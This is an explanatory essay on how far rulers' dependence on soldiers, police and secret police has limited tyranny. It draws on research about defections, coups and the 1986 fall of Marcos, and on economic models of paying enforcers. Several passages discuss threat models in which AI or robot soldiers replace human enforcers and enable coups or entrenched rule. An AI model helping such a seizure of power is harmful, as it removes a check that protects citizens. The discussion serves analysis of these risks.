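# How much the need for human enforcers has actually constrained tyranny

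## Why rulers need enforcers and how enforcers can fail them

Rulers who govern by force depend on other people to make arrests, guard prisons and fire on crowds. These enforcers include soldiers, police, secret police, militia members and guards. Any of them may refuse, shirk, desert or turn on the ruler, and the limit that this possibility sets on him is the enforcer check. How strong the check has been is disputed, and writers on AI have recently joined the debate by asking what would change if machines did the enforcers' work.

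The number of enforcers a ruler needs varies widely. In *Dictators and their Secret Police*, the political scientist Greitens compared the staff of internal security agencies with the populations they watched. East Germany had one officer for every 166 people, or one for every 67 if informants count as staff. The Gestapo, the political police of Nazi Germany, had about one for every 2,000 around 1940, and the Soviet Union had one for every 5,830. In a country of ten million, the East German ratio would mean about 60,000 officers and the Gestapo's ratio 5,000. So even a thinly staffed regime relies on thousands of people to do this work, not counting the army.

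Rulers also have reason to fear their enforcers. Greitens calls coercive institutions both a dictator's last defence and the chief obstacle to his survival, because an agency that can crush a protest may also be able to remove him. In her account, a ruler can't fully protect himself against both coups and popular unrest. To guard against a coup, he should split his forces into rival agencies and recruit them from a narrow, trusted part of society. To deal with unrest, he should build one agency that recruits widely, since it will gather better intelligence about ordinary people. Saddam Hussein's Iraq had several security bodies and no authority to coordinate them, while East Germany relied on a single ministry, the Stasi.

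### The forces a ruler commands

A regime's coercive apparatus is all the organisations it uses to repress. In *Mass Protests and the Military*, Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer (2018) argue against treating it as one body that either obeys or doesn't, because the regular army does a different job from the rest. Soldiers with military weapons are the last line of defence. By the time tanks appear in the streets, police and other domestic forces have usually tried and failed to contain the protest.

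Croissant and colleagues define a dictator's endgame as a situation in which a mass, mostly peaceful movement demands that the ruler go, the police cannot contain it, and he needs the army to survive. His survival then depends on the loyalty of his generals, as the later book *Dictators' endgames*, by Croissant, Eschenauer-Engler and Kuehn, puts it. Much of the best evidence on the enforcer check comes from these rare moments. It is less informative about ordinary days, when police and security services do most of the repressing. Croissant and colleagues point out that in communist Eastern Europe and in Tunisia under Zine al-Abidine Ben Ali, the army mostly stayed out of internal security because specialised agencies handled it. When an army in such a country refuses to shoot, it may be refusing a job that those agencies had done for years.

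Secret police are the best known of these specialised agencies. *Guardians of the Regime* (Mehrl, Pfander and colleagues, 2025) defines them as agencies that work inside the country against political opponents, combine intelligence work with violent policing, and operate independently of the other security forces. This excludes intelligence services that only watch dissidents and security branches that report to the army. By a count that Mehrl and colleagues cite, secret police existed in less than a third of all non-democracies between 1950 and 2018, and they were the norm mainly in Europe and Central Asia. Most autocrats have therefore relied on some other mix of forces.

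That mix can include pro-government militias, armed groups that are aligned with the government but stand outside the regular forces. They work with the state against common enemies but, as Ahram (2016) explains in *Pro Government Militias and the Repertoires of Illicit State Violence*, lack the legal standing of the army and the police to bear arms. *States, the security sector, and the monopoly of violence*, which introduced the main database of these groups, separates informal militias from semi-official ones and records whether they are linked to the government through the ruling party, an individual leader or the military. A later version of the database, described by Carey, Mitchell and Paula (2022) in *The Life, Death, and Diversity of Pro-Government Militias*, covers 504 groups. Militias matter for the enforcer check because they may give a ruler someone else to send when soldiers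 hesitate.

### How enforcers fail a ruler

Refusal here means any failure by enforcers to carry out an order to coerce, whether they say no, silently ignore the order or work slowly. These forms differ in how many people must take part and how much they harm the ruler.

The simplest way for enforcers to fail a ruler is to refuse openly. In 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian, commander of the 38th Group Army, resisted when China's leaders wanted to use his troops against the protesters in Beijing. A military court tried him in secret the next year, and Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025) includes a transcript of the hearing. In leaked footage of the trial, he tells the judges that he had hoped for a political solution and, as a commander, "did not want to take part", according to Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026). He reportedly received five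 years in prison. The army went into Beijing anyway and killed hundreds of people.

Slow or feigned compliance is harder to illustrate, because it works only as long as nobody notices. Suppose a police captain has orders to search a street for dissidents. He waits until dark, knocks on two doors and reports that he found no one. He has in effect refused the order, but the file shows that he carried it out. Such cases are also hard to classify in datasets of army behaviour. Croissant and colleagues sort what an army does in an endgame into repression, loyalty shift and coup, so an army that deployed but deliberately acted slowly would have to be counted as one of the three. Counts of refusal are therefore probably too low, by an unknown amount.

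Desertion is also an act of individuals, but it leaves more evidence. In Syria in 2011, elite units obeyed Bashar al-Assad's orders to attack demonstrators, and a significant number of soldiers deserted afterwards. Croissant and colleagues distinguish desertion from defection, in which all or a large part of a force stops supporting the ruler. The distinction matters because an army can lose many soldiers and still fight for the regime as an institution, which is roughly what happened in Syria as the protests turned into a civil war.

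An army can defect by doing nothing. In Czechoslovakia and East Germany in 1989, and in South Korea in 1960, the army stayed in its barracks while protesters filled the streets. Inaction counts as defection only if the ruler wanted the army to act, and Croissant and colleagues' definition requires that the army decline to use large-scale force despite the dictator's order or request. Researchers classifying a case therefore have to find out what the ruler asked for, and rulers who fall don't always leave a clear record of it.

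In other cases the army openly sympathises with the protesters. Philippine forces backed the "people power" movement against Ferdinand Marcos in 1986. In Tunisia in early 2011, soldiers climbed out of their armoured vehicles to pose for photographs with demonstrators, and Ben Ali went into exile in Saudi Arabia. Croissant and colleagues class both open sympathy and staying in barracks as a loyalty shift, in which the army declines to suppress the protesters, or backs them, without taking power itself.

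A coup goes further, with soldiers or other insiders trying to remove the ruler or seize power illegally. In February 2011 Egypt's generals pressed President Hosni Mubarak to quit, and a council of officers then took over the government. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) presents the standard dataset of coups. To be included, the plotters must come from within the state, so the Tanzanian invasion that drove out the Ugandan dictator Idi Amin in 1979 does not qualify. They must target the chief executive, which rules out a mutiny by Nepalese police over bad food. They must also act illegally, which excludes the lawful pressure of a Thai general who advised his prime minister to step down in 2008. In the updated data that Powell and Thyne maintain, a coup succeeds only if the plotters or their agents hold power for at least seven days. The Soviet officials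 who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev in 1991 lasted three days, so their attempt counts as a failure.

Powell and Thyne leave out plots and rumours of plots, partly because governments invent them to justify repression. This is sensible for a dataset, but it means the count excludes plots that rulers discover in time or that officers abandon.

The other ways enforcers fail a ruler are all responses to an order, but officers can launch a coup when nobody has asked them to hurt anyone. They may want a better budget, or the presidency. The frequency of coups is good evidence that rulers have reason to fear the people who protect them, but much weaker evidence that those people object to repression.

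### The fall of a ruler and the end of a regime

When enforcers do bring a ruler down, the system he ran may survive him. Leader exit is the fall of one ruler. Regime end is the fall of the group and the rules through which he governed. Geddes, Wright and Frantz, in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, define a regime by the formal and informal rules that settle which interests the leadership group represents and whether that group can constrain the dictator. They then show how differently an exit can turn out:

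- Islamic extremists assassinated President Anwar Sadat of Egypt in 1981. Mubarak, an officer from his inner circle, replaced him, and the regime carried on.
- Ben Ali fled Tunisia in 2011, and members of the elite that had supported him cooperated to move the country toward democracy.
- The Shah of Iran lost power to mass protests in 1979, and a new autocracy under Muslim clerics took the place of the monarchy.

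In Geddes and colleagues' data on autocracies since the Second World War, only about 45 percent of leadership changes ended the regime, and fewer than a quarter led to democracy. The average leader lasted roughly seven years, and the average regime about twice as long. Regimes tend to fall with their leader where one man personally controls policy and appointments, but a ruling party often changes its leader and stays in power.

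Insiders sometimes remove a ruler to save the regime. In October 1989 senior East German communists pushed out their leader, Erich Honecker, because they worried that his hard line against the protests would bring them all down, but the regime fell soon after. Egypt's officers were more successful. They removed Mubarak in 2011, allowed elections, and overthrew the elected president in 2013. Abdel Fattah al-Sisi, the general who led the second coup, became president in 2014. If a study's data ended in February 2011, Egypt would appear as a case of enforcers ending a dictator's rule, although officers were in charge again by 2014. Whether the need for enforcers constrained tyranny in Egypt therefore depends on whether tyranny means Mubarak or the system that produced him.

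### What it would mean for the check to constrain tyranny

Enforcers might block a would-be tyrant at three points. They can stop him from seizing power, as in Senegal in 1962, when Prime Minister Mamadou Dia's attempted coup failed because he could not win support throughout the military. They can stop him from keeping power by declining to defend him once a crowd is too large for the police to control. And they can stop him from committing atrocities, since mass killing requires people willing to kill. An army that is reliable at one of these points might fail him at another.

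The claim that the need for enforcers constrains tyranny can mean that enforcers often refuse, that their refusal changes what happens, or that rulers hold back because they fear refusal. The following sections test each claim separately, because any one could be true while the others are false.

Enforcers can refuse orders often without constraining a ruler much. Xu Qinxian refused and the killing went ahead, so if many generals had refused with the same result, refusal would be frequent but a weak check. Refusals by armies may instead be rare but always followed by the ruler's fall. Even then, soldiers may abandon a ruler because they can see that he is about to fall, in which case their refusal would be a symptom of his weakness and would have added little to it.

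The claim about fear is the hardest to test. A ruler who expects his soldiers to refuse an order may never give it, which leaves no refusal to count. A low rate of refusal could therefore mean either that enforcers obey nearly any order or that rulers give only the orders they expect to be obeyed. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the cases we can observe are not a fair sample. Greitens identifies a related one in research on repression, much of which looks only at cases where the security forces had already failed to detect or deter opposition, and so leaves out the cases where prevention succeeded.

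Some evidence suggests that rulers' fear of their enforcers shapes what they do, though it does not always make them more restrained. Greitens argues that a ruler who worries most about coups builds a fragmented and socially exclusive security apparatus. Its agents have reasons to escalate violence and lack the intelligence to pick out particular opponents, so more civilians suffer. A ruler who feared only that his soldiers would not shoot might behave differently, perhaps by offering the crowd concessions or looking for soldiers from another region who had fewer qualms.

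## The case that the need for enforcers holds tyranny back

Étienne de la Boétie argued that rulers depend on obedience in *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude*, which he wrote as a student in France around 1552. He asked why whole nations suffer under one man who has only the power they give him. He thought that if people stopped serving the tyrant, the tyrant would fall without being pushed, like a statue that had lost its base.

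La Boétie doubted that guards keep a tyrant safe, claiming that more Roman emperors were killed by their own archers than were saved by their guards. In his account, a tyrant stays in power through a chain of people who gain from his rule. He listens to five or six men, six hundred profit under them, and those six hundred find posts for six thousand more, until the chain includes millions. The tyrant needs all of these people, but they also have reasons to want him to stay.

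The Scottish philosopher David Hume came closer to the idea that needing enforcers limits a ruler in *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741). He argued that force is always on the side of the governed, so the few who govern have only opinion to support them. A sultan of Egypt might drive his harmless subjects "like brute beasts", but he had to lead his Mamluks, the soldiers who kept him in power, by their opinion. Hume also doubted that rewards could create authority from nothing, since people expect favours only from a ruler whose authority already exists or seems likely to. A soldier won't serve for promised wages if he expects the ruler to fall before paying them.

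Hannah Arendt, a twentieth-century German-born political theorist, distinguished power, which people have when they act together, from violence, which relies on instruments. In a passage of *On Violence* that opens the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013), she argued that no government had ever rested on violence alone, since even a totalitarian ruler who governs by torture needs secret police and informers. Gene Sharp, an American scholar of nonviolent resistance, based a strategy on the same idea in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973). He argued that every source of a ruler's power, including skilled people and material resources, depends on obedience, as does the ability to punish, because someone has to carry out the punishment.

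Sharp's "consent" includes much that most people wouldn't call consent. He counted habit and fear among the reasons people obey, so a man who pays his taxes because he fears prison is still upholding the regime. With consent defined this broadly, it is almost a truism that a ruler would fall if everybody stopped obeying. The theory is more useful when it identifies which people have to stop, and writers on AI have concentrated on the enforcers.

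### The argument as writers on AI make it

Arendt (1969), in *Reflections on Violence*, repeated a prediction that robot soldiers would make human ones obsolete within a few years. In *On Violence*, she wrote that only robot soldiers could let a ruler do without a power base, since one man could then destroy whomever he pleased by pressing a button. Roger Berkowitz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Total Domination*, applied the passage to AI and drones.

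Heather Roff, a scholar of international relations, made this argument in 2016 on the politics blog Duck of Minerva. Most of the debate about autonomous weapons concerned war, but she asked how an authoritarian ruler might use them at home. She wrote that such rulers have always relied on people to terrorise the population, and that people are corruptible, insincere, jealous and fickle. A ruler therefore has to keep at least some of them satisfied with money or status. If machines did the work, he would no longer need to please "fickle humans" or worry that they might ask for a raise.

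Roff considered the objection that a ruler would still need a large bureaucracy, and bureaucrats expect rewards. She accepted this but replied that nobody has seen a system of oppression that didn't depend on people, so past experience may be a poor guide. To the objection that people eventually rise up against constant terror, she answered that this depends on the ruler's technology and his access to foreign aid or easy revenue. She offered no cases to show how often unsatisfied enforcers had brought down rulers, but her argument requires only the weaker premise that rulers have had to keep rewarding them.

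Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, researchers who study the effects of advanced AI, gives more weight to conscience. They call people's reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders "a crucial check on power" throughout history. They think soldiers in mature democracies rarely attempt coups because they are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. A plotter then has to persuade people who each expect the others to refuse. But Davidson and his co-authors also note that a few battalions have been enough for a coup when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. In those cases, the disapproval of most of the army won't stop a coup unless some soldiers act against it.

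Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* cites a more recent example, the South Korean commanders who refused orders during the 2024 constitutional crisis and probably prevented something worse. President Yoon Suk Yeol had declared martial law on 3 December, and the National Assembly voted it down within hours. This is a good example of soldiers protecting a democracy, but it is weaker evidence about tyranny, since the commanders could see that a working parliament opposed the order.

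The AI company Anthropic makes much the same argument in *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character it wants its model Claude to have. Anthropic argues that people who tried to grab power illegitimately have needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to implement policies and citizens to comply, and that this need acts as a "natural check". It wants Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that such power grabs require, and to refuse to help with them, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

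Roff's enforcers restrain a ruler because they want things from him, while the soldiers that Anthropic and Forethought have in mind restrain him because there are things they won't do. A ruler can satisfy Roff's enforcers with money, but it is less clear what he can offer those soldiers.

### The Philippines in 1986

People who argue that the need for enforcers restrains tyranny can most easily point to the fall of Ferdinand Marcos. He had been president of the Philippines since 1965 and had ruled under martial law from 1972 to 1981. On 7 February 1986 he held an early election against Corazon Aquino, whose husband, an opposition leader, had been assassinated at Manila airport in 1983 while soldiers were escorting him. Civilians were the first to refuse to cooperate. Two days after the vote, around thirty computer operators walked out of the official count, saying the figures were being manipulated.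 The National Assembly declared Marcos the winner anyway.

The soldiers' part in Marcos's fall began when officers close to the defence minister, Juan Ponce Enrile, plotted to storm the presidential palace. The chief of staff, General Fabian Ver, found out. On 22 February Enrile, expecting arrest, took refuge in a military camp in Manila with a few hundred men. Ver's deputy, Fidel Ramos, joined him, and the two announced that they had withdrawn their support from Marcos. That night Cardinal Jaime Sin, the archbishop of Manila, asked people over Catholic radio to go and protect the rebels. By the next day a huge crowd filled the avenue outside the camp.

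Over the next two days, one unit after another failed to attack:

- On 23 February marines in armoured vehicles under Brigadier General Artemio Tadiar drove toward the rebels, met people kneeling and praying in the road, and turned back without firing.
- Early on 24 February a helicopter unit under Colonel Antonio Sotelo, sent against the rebels, landed in their camp and joined them.
- Later that morning Colonel Braulio Balbas, whose marines had howitzers in range of the camp, received an order to fire. He replied that he was still getting the guns into position, and he eventually withdrew without firing.

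On 25 February Aquino took the oath as president. Marcos held his own inauguration the same day, then left the palace that night in American helicopters. The country had a new constitution by 1987. But some of the officers who had started the revolt also took part in repeated attempts to overthrow Aquino.

Marcos had soldiers and heavy weapons close to the rebels, and his commanders gave orders to attack, but the men who could have carried out those orders didn't. For defenders of the check, this is about as strong as evidence gets. Balbas is also a rare documented example of feigned compliance.

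But Enrile first fell out with Marcos over power, and he broke with him openly when he was about to be arrested. The later refusals may also have depended on the earlier ones, because each gave the next officer more reason to think that firing would put him on the losing side. By then Marcos had also lost American backing, and a senator close to President Ronald Reagan had advised him to go. It is hard to tell from one case whether such refusals bring rulers down or happen because the rulers are already weak.

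### How the check could work without any refusals

Marcos governed for twenty years before his army split. Those who think the need for enforcers holds tyranny back can argue that it constrained him during those years too, and point to what he did to keep his soldiers loyal. He enlarged the armed forces, let favoured generals stay on past retirement age, and made Ver, his former bodyguard and a man from his own province, chief of staff. On this view, refusals are rare because rulers anticipate them and buy loyalty, share power, or avoid giving orders that would provoke them.

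In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues explain how leaders pay for support. They call the people with some say in choosing a leader the selectorate. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support he needs to stay in power. A leader with a small coalition can buy its members with private rewards such as cash, jobs and monopolies. As the coalition grows, each member's share shrinks, and policies that benefit everybody become the cheaper way to keep support. The pay a leader must offer also depends on how easily he can replace people. A guard who knows that a thousand others would take his job can't ask for much.

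Paying enforcers raises a problem of trust, because soldiers usually do the dangerous work before they receive the reward. In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008), the economist Roger Myerson models a leader who needs captains to fight his rivals and promises them an income if he wins. Once he has won, he is tempted to keep the money. If the captains deal with him separately and don't communicate with each other, each can punish only his own mistreatment, and the leader can credibly promise pay to only a limited number of them. Myerson proves that such a leader would be better off if he could commit to a larger force.

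A ruler can make his promises to pay his captains believable by gathering them into a court, where they would all learn if he cheated one of them. Even if a courtier is only absent without explanation, the others know that something is wrong. If they would all abandon him for cheating one of them, he has a reason to pay them all, and they have a reason to believe he will. In Myerson's model, a ruler is therefore stronger when his supporters can bring him down, which would explain why autocrats tolerate powerful generals.

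Myerson also gives the lowest income for which a captain will fight, c(δ + λ)/p, where c is what a battle costs the captain, δ is the rate at which he discounts future income, λ is the expected number of challengers a year, and p is the leader's chance of winning. If c is 10, δ is 0.05 and λ is 0.2 (one challenger every five years on average), each captain needs about 2.8 a year when the leader has a 90 percent chance of winning, and 5 when the chance is 50 percent. Since the leader's chances depend on how many captains turn up, a rumour that some will stay at home raises the income the others need.

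A ruler who can afford an army may still be afraid to arm it well. The political scientist Milan Svolik treats this as moral hazard, in which an agent can use what his employer gives him against the employer's interests. He expects soldiers to interfere in politics most often where the threat from the masses is moderate. Rulers who face a small threat can keep the army weak, and rulers who face an enormous one give the generals what they want before the generals have to intervene. When the threat is moderate, the ruler and the generals each test how far they can push the other.

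The political scientists Tiberiu Dragu and Adam Przeworski apply similar reasoning to preventive repression, the routine work of stopping opponents before they can organise. In their model, security agents can use their position to gain political influence at the ruler's expense or to enrich themselves through corruption. Dragu and Przeworski find that the ruler is less likely to survive when his agents have the option of corruption, even though corruption doesn't directly reduce his income.

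A numerical example shows the effect on a ruler's choices. Suppose keeping office is worth 100 to a ruler and losing it is worth nothing. Protesters fill the capital. If he orders a crackdown, he stays in office if the troops obey and falls if they refuse. He could instead make a concession, such as freeing prisoners, which would keep him safely in office but leave him 15 worse off, with a total of 85. Before ordering a crackdown, he can pay the troops bonuses, and every 4 he spends halves the chance that they refuse.

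| Chance of refusal without bonuses | Best bonus | Chance of refusal after bonus | Value of ordering the crackdown | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 5% | 95 | Cracks down |
| 10% | 4 | 5% | 91 | Cracks down |
| 20% | 8 | 5% | 87 | Cracks down |
| 40% | 12 | 5% | 83 | Concedes |
| 80% | 16 | 5% | 79 | Concedes |

When the chance of refusal starts at 20 percent, a bonus of 8 halves it twice, to 5 percent. The crackdown is then worth 95 minus 8, or 87, which is more than the ruler would keep by conceding. When the chance starts at 40 percent, he would have to pay 12 to bring it down to 5 percent, and the remaining 83 is less than he would keep by conceding. Greater reluctance among the troops therefore raises the bonus he has to pay until conceding becomes the better choice.

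A researcher who counted refusals in these five cases would expect the same 5 percent rate in every crackdown that took place and would never observe the two most reluctant armies. The researcher could easily conclude that soldiers nearly always obey. The numbers are invented, and the ruler knows far more than a real one would, but the same selection effect makes it hard to measure how much the need for enforcers restrains real rulers.

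### What would show the argument to be false

This argument can explain both refusals and their absence, so almost any evidence can fit it, and its defenders need to say what would count against it. Records of a regime's private meetings would be strong evidence against it if they showed leaders deciding whether to shoot without ever discussing whether the troops would obey. So would a finding that rulers with unusually dependable forces repress no more than similar rulers with doubtful ones. The claim that rulers pay enforcers in advance would also look weak if enforcers' pay and privileges stayed flat as unrest grew.

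East Germany offers some of the best evidence of an order to attack being withheld. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, where the authorities had assembled thousands of police, soldiers and factory militiamen. Some militiamen had refused to report. The leadership in Berlin gave no clear order to attack, and the local party official in charge pulled his forces back. He had doubts about his men, but he also faced a far larger crowd than he had expected and a Soviet government that was unlikely to help. Any of these might have been enough to stop him.

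Marcos's behaviour is similarly ambiguous. On 24 February, in front of television cameras, Ver asked him for permission to attack, and Marcos told him to disperse the crowd without shooting. The order to Balbas to open fire went out the same morning. Marcos may have feared that the troops would refuse, but he also had an American audience to consider.

A ruler who doubts his forces' loyalty sometimes pursues the same aim by another method. After General Xu Qinxian resisted his orders in 1989, China's leaders used units from several military regions to clear Beijing. If worries about reliability influenced that choice, they affected who did the killing and possibly when it happened. Greitens finds that fear of coups leads rulers to build more violent security agencies. This is worse for the argument that the need for enforcers restrains rulers, because here a ruler's fear of his enforcers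 makes civilians less safe.

A comparison of reliable and unreliable forces would be more convincing than any of these cases. Bahrain's monarchy recruits many foreigners into its security forces, presumably in part because they have few ties to the local population. It put down mass protests in 2011, which fits the argument, although Saudi troops also helped. There is plenty of evidence that rulers spend money on their enforcers and arrange their forces out of fear of them, but much weaker evidence that rulers have held back from violence because they expected their enforcers to refuse.

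### Who receives the price

Even if rulers pay heavily for loyalty, the public may gain nothing, because the money goes to the enforcers and the public supplies it through taxes or bribes. La Boétie thought that a tyrant's underlings put up with his abuse because he let them abuse others in turn. Myerson says explicitly that the state in his model is founded on a contract between the leader and the supporters who help him defeat his rivals, and that the general population isn't a party to it. His captains will desert a leader who cheats one of them, but nothing in the model makes them desert him for mistreating the public.

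Enforcers are also too few for general benefits to be a cheap way of pleasing them. A country of ten million people with East Germany's ratio of security officers to population would have about 60,000 officers. A ruler with $600 million to spend could give each officer $10,000 or everyone in the country $60. Private rewards are therefore the obvious way to buy loyalty, even in one of the most heavily policed states on record.

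The defenders' best answer is that some enforcers are hard to buy. In the example above, the public gains only in the bottom two rows, where the bonus and the remaining 5 percent risk of refusal are together worse for the ruler than a concession. If a bonus of 2 instead of 4 were enough to halve the chance of refusal, he would order the crackdown in every row. So the public's protection depends on how large a bonus it takes to overcome a soldier's reluctance, which probably depends on the reason for that reluctance. A ruler can pay a guard who wants a bigger house, but he may not be able to find a sum in an afternoon that would persuade a conscript whose sister is in the crowd.

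This makes the protection uneven. Soldiers who would refuse to fire on unarmed people may be willing to stand at a checkpoint, and a policeman can arrest a journalist without feeling he has done anything terrible. The need for enforcers could therefore prevent a massacre of a crowd in the capital but do very little for a dissident whom two officers take from his flat at night.

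## The case that tyrants have seldom lacked people who obey

Sceptics think that rulers have rarely struggled to find people to carry out their violence, even against a crowd in the capital. Their case consists of four claims:

- Loyal forces are the norm. When a ruler orders his army or police to repress people, they usually do it.
- Defection usually follows weakness. Soldiers abandon rulers who are already losing, so their refusal seldom decides the outcome.
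- Rulers can find willing hands for almost any act. If one unit refuses, another will do the job.
- Revolts are rare mainly because people cannot act together, and soldiers' reluctance to shoot does little to change that.

Few writers have used these claims to answer the argument about AI. The claims come mostly from economists and political scientists writing about dictatorship, and someone who accepts one may reject another.

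### Caplan on how totalitarian regimes ended

In "The Totalitarian Threat," a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asked why the most oppressive governments of the twentieth century hadn't lasted longer. He calls these governments totalitarian because they tried to remake human nature through an all-embracing ideology, a single party and police terror, as in Stalin's Soviet Union, Nazi Germany and Mao's China. He thinks ordinary authoritarian governments, which don't attempt this, have been quite durable.

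Caplan concludes that totalitarian regimes could have survived much longer than they did. Only military defeat removed the Nazis, and he thinks Hitler could have ruled for life with the less aggressive foreign policy his generals preferred. Caplan's claim that Hitler faced no serious internal opposition is too strong. Officers tried to kill Hitler with a bomb in July 1944, though they failed, and Germany was already losing the war by then.

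Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their regimes softened under their successors. Nikita Khrushchev kept the basic structure of Stalin's state but killed far fewer people and released most of the slave labourers. In China, Deng Xiaoping in effect returned farming to private hands. Mikhail Gorbachev's moderate reforms snowballed until the Soviet Union broke up. Caplan argues that these systems changed because the new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth, not because the systems had stopped working. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and conditions were comparatively good when the reforms began. Senior officials could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier, and they lost faith in their own system.

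A totalitarian regime could protect its future leaders from such doubts by cutting off contact with the outside world. But it would then learn little from other countries, and might fall so far behind that they could remove it at little risk to themselves. Caplan therefore thinks totalitarianism would be most stable under a single world government, whose leaders would have no rivals and no better system to compare their own with.

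Enforcers who refuse orders play almost no part in this account. Caplan introduces it with a passage from George Orwell's *1984* that lists four ways for a ruling group to fall: foreign conquest, a revolt of the masses, a strong and discontented middle group, and the loss of its own will to govern. Disloyal generals might belong to the middle group, but Orwell thought the rulers' own attitude mattered most.

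Caplan therefore expects better surveillance to help a regime catch dissidents but not to make it last longer, because after Stalin the Soviet state could keep people afraid by jailing a few thousand a year. In his view, closet sceptics who rise within the party threaten such a regime, so he worries about any technology that would solve the problem of succession. Brain scans or genetic tests might screen sceptics out, and drugs might make people docile. He thinks Stalin and Mao would probably still be in power if life extension had kept them in peak condition.

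Caplan estimates a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last at least another thousand. His estimate rises to 25 percent if the number of countries falls to one and drops to 0.1 percent if the number doesn't fall at all. With cheap genetic screening for personality, it is 3 percent if parents remain free to choose and 10 percent if governments regulate the screening extensively. He admits that these figures involve guesswork, but they show that he worries much more about political unification than about any single invention.

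Caplan doesn't include machine soldiers in his list of technologies. By his reasoning, they would do little for a totalitarian regime, since its human enforcers already obeyed. Replacing party officials with machines might do more, because a reliably obedient machine wouldn't become a closet sceptic, but Caplan doesn't draw this conclusion.

Caplan's evidence is thin, as he acknowledges, because the fall of the Soviet bloc basically counts as one case. It can also be hard to tell why a leader held back. He may have lost faith in the system, or he may have doubted that his troops would shoot, as the official in charge at Leipzig did in 1989. If such doubts were common, Caplan's account would leave out part of how the need for enforcers restrains leaders.

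### Forces that usually obey

If human enforcers nearly always obey, machines that always obey would rarely change what happens. Machines might be cheaper than soldiers, but the ruler would already have the obedience that writers on AI expect machines to give him.

Institutions are designed to encourage obedience. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, notes that military law presumes orders from the proper civilian authorities to be lawful. An officer who refuses one must therefore overcome that presumption, and he may face a court before anyone knows whether he was right.

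The post *The easiest pathway to control is through executive power*, on the forum LessWrong, applies similar doubts to AI. It argues that refusals by subordinates are a weaker check on an American president than people assume. Much of what he would need to do to secure power wouldn't be flagrantly illegal, so subordinates would seldom receive an order they clearly ought to refuse. He would mostly need potential opponents to do nothing, and he could make each step ambiguous enough that doing nothing seemed sensible.

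The same author thinks people overrate drone armies as a route to power, but expects advanced AI to let a ruler who has consolidated power keep it permanently. So even if human enforcers are a weak check on tyrants, AI could still do harm by helping rulers in ways other than replacing people who might refuse orders.

*Near-Term Risk*, a 2013 post on the same forum, argued that a tyrant has to convince human soldiers, who can revolt, but wouldn't have to convince drones. One commenter replied that drones might raise the chance of such a takeover from perhaps 0.1 percent to 0.3 percent, because commanders mostly wouldn't want to do the things their soldiers would refuse to do. That is little reassurance about a ruler who does want to do those things, and even on the commenter's guesses the risk triples.

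### Willing hands

In a 2017 Effective Altruism Forum post opposing efforts to ban lethal autonomous weapons, Kyle Bogosian, who had served in a field artillery unit, questioned how much conscience human soldiers bring to killing. He wrote that soldiers learn to fight as a mechanical procedure and memorise rules of engagement, which he described as an algorithm for when they may use deadly force.

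Bogosian used an artillery bombardment as an example. An officer in the field requests fire on an enemy position. A fire direction centre checks that the shells won't hit civilians or friendly troops, then passes the angle to the gun crews, who fire. Each person does a small job, and nobody stops to consider whether the killing is moral. If armies work this way, replacing the crews with machines removes less moral judgement than critics suppose. He also thought that a machine able to reason about military rules might be as sceptical of strange and apparently unlawful orders as a soldier is.

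Bogosian's argument is about war, and it applies less well to soldiers facing a crowd of fellow citizens. Gun crews fire at coordinates, while the marines in Manila in 1986 could see people kneeling in front of them. The soldiers he describes also obey only lawful orders, which is the kind of limit relied on by those who argue that enforcers restrain tyrants. But much everyday repression resembles the bombardment he describes. One official compiles a list of names, another signs the warrants and a third drives the van, and none of them has to feel responsible for what happens to the prisoner.

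A ruler also doesn't need the average person to be willing to serve as an enforcer. If one in fifty of the seven million adults in a country of ten million would take a job in its security services, the ruler would have 140,000 candidates, more than twice as many as he would need even at East Germany's ratio. But he needs time to find and train them, so he can replace reluctant enforcers more easily over several years than during a sudden uprising.

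Sceptics can add that human enforcers sometimes do worse than their orders require. Another commenter on *Near-Term Risk* pointed out that soldiers in recent wars had tortured and raped on their own initiative, and that a drone wouldn't do so out of boredom. A ruler who can recruit such people can terrorise a population without machines, although machines would remove the need to find them.

### Refusal as a symptom

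Soldiers have a selfish reason to desert a failing ruler. In a footnote to *Mises' democracy–dictatorship equivalence theorem*, Caplan (2007) observes that if successful rebels punish those who didn't help them, it is prudent to back whichever side you expect to win. A colonel who reasons like this will stay loyal while the ruler looks strong and defect when the treasury is empty or a foreign ally withdraws, so his defection may be only a symptom of the ruler's decline.

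This weakens the AI argument less than it first appears to. If a ruler has run out of money and friends, and his soldiers leave because they think he is finished, machines that stayed might keep him in power for years. To show that machines would make no difference, sceptics have to show that he would have fallen even if his troops had stayed loyal.

### Why people who hate a regime stay at home

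Caplan's 2007 paper is mainly a critique of the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises, who thought that public opinion determines policy in dictatorships as well as democracies, because a discontented majority will eventually overthrow an unpopular ruler. Caplan's chief counter-example is Stalin's collectivisation of agriculture, which began in 1928. Most Soviet citizens were farmers who bitterly opposed it, but by 1933 the state had almost eliminated private farming, and Stalin remained in power.

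Caplan uses an argument from the economist Gordon Tullock to explain why majorities put up with this. Tullock imagined a citizen who believes that a revolution would bring better government. Joining might raise its chance of success from 0.53278 to 0.53279, a gain of one in 100,000, but would greatly raise his chance of being hurt. If he would pay $100 to avoid the dangers of joining, he should join only if the new government would be worth more than $10 million to him. He also gets the new government if the revolution succeeds without him. Similarly, Caplan argues that a bodyguard who wants Stalin dead may still sensibly guard him faithfully if the pay is good and an assassination attempt would probably fail.

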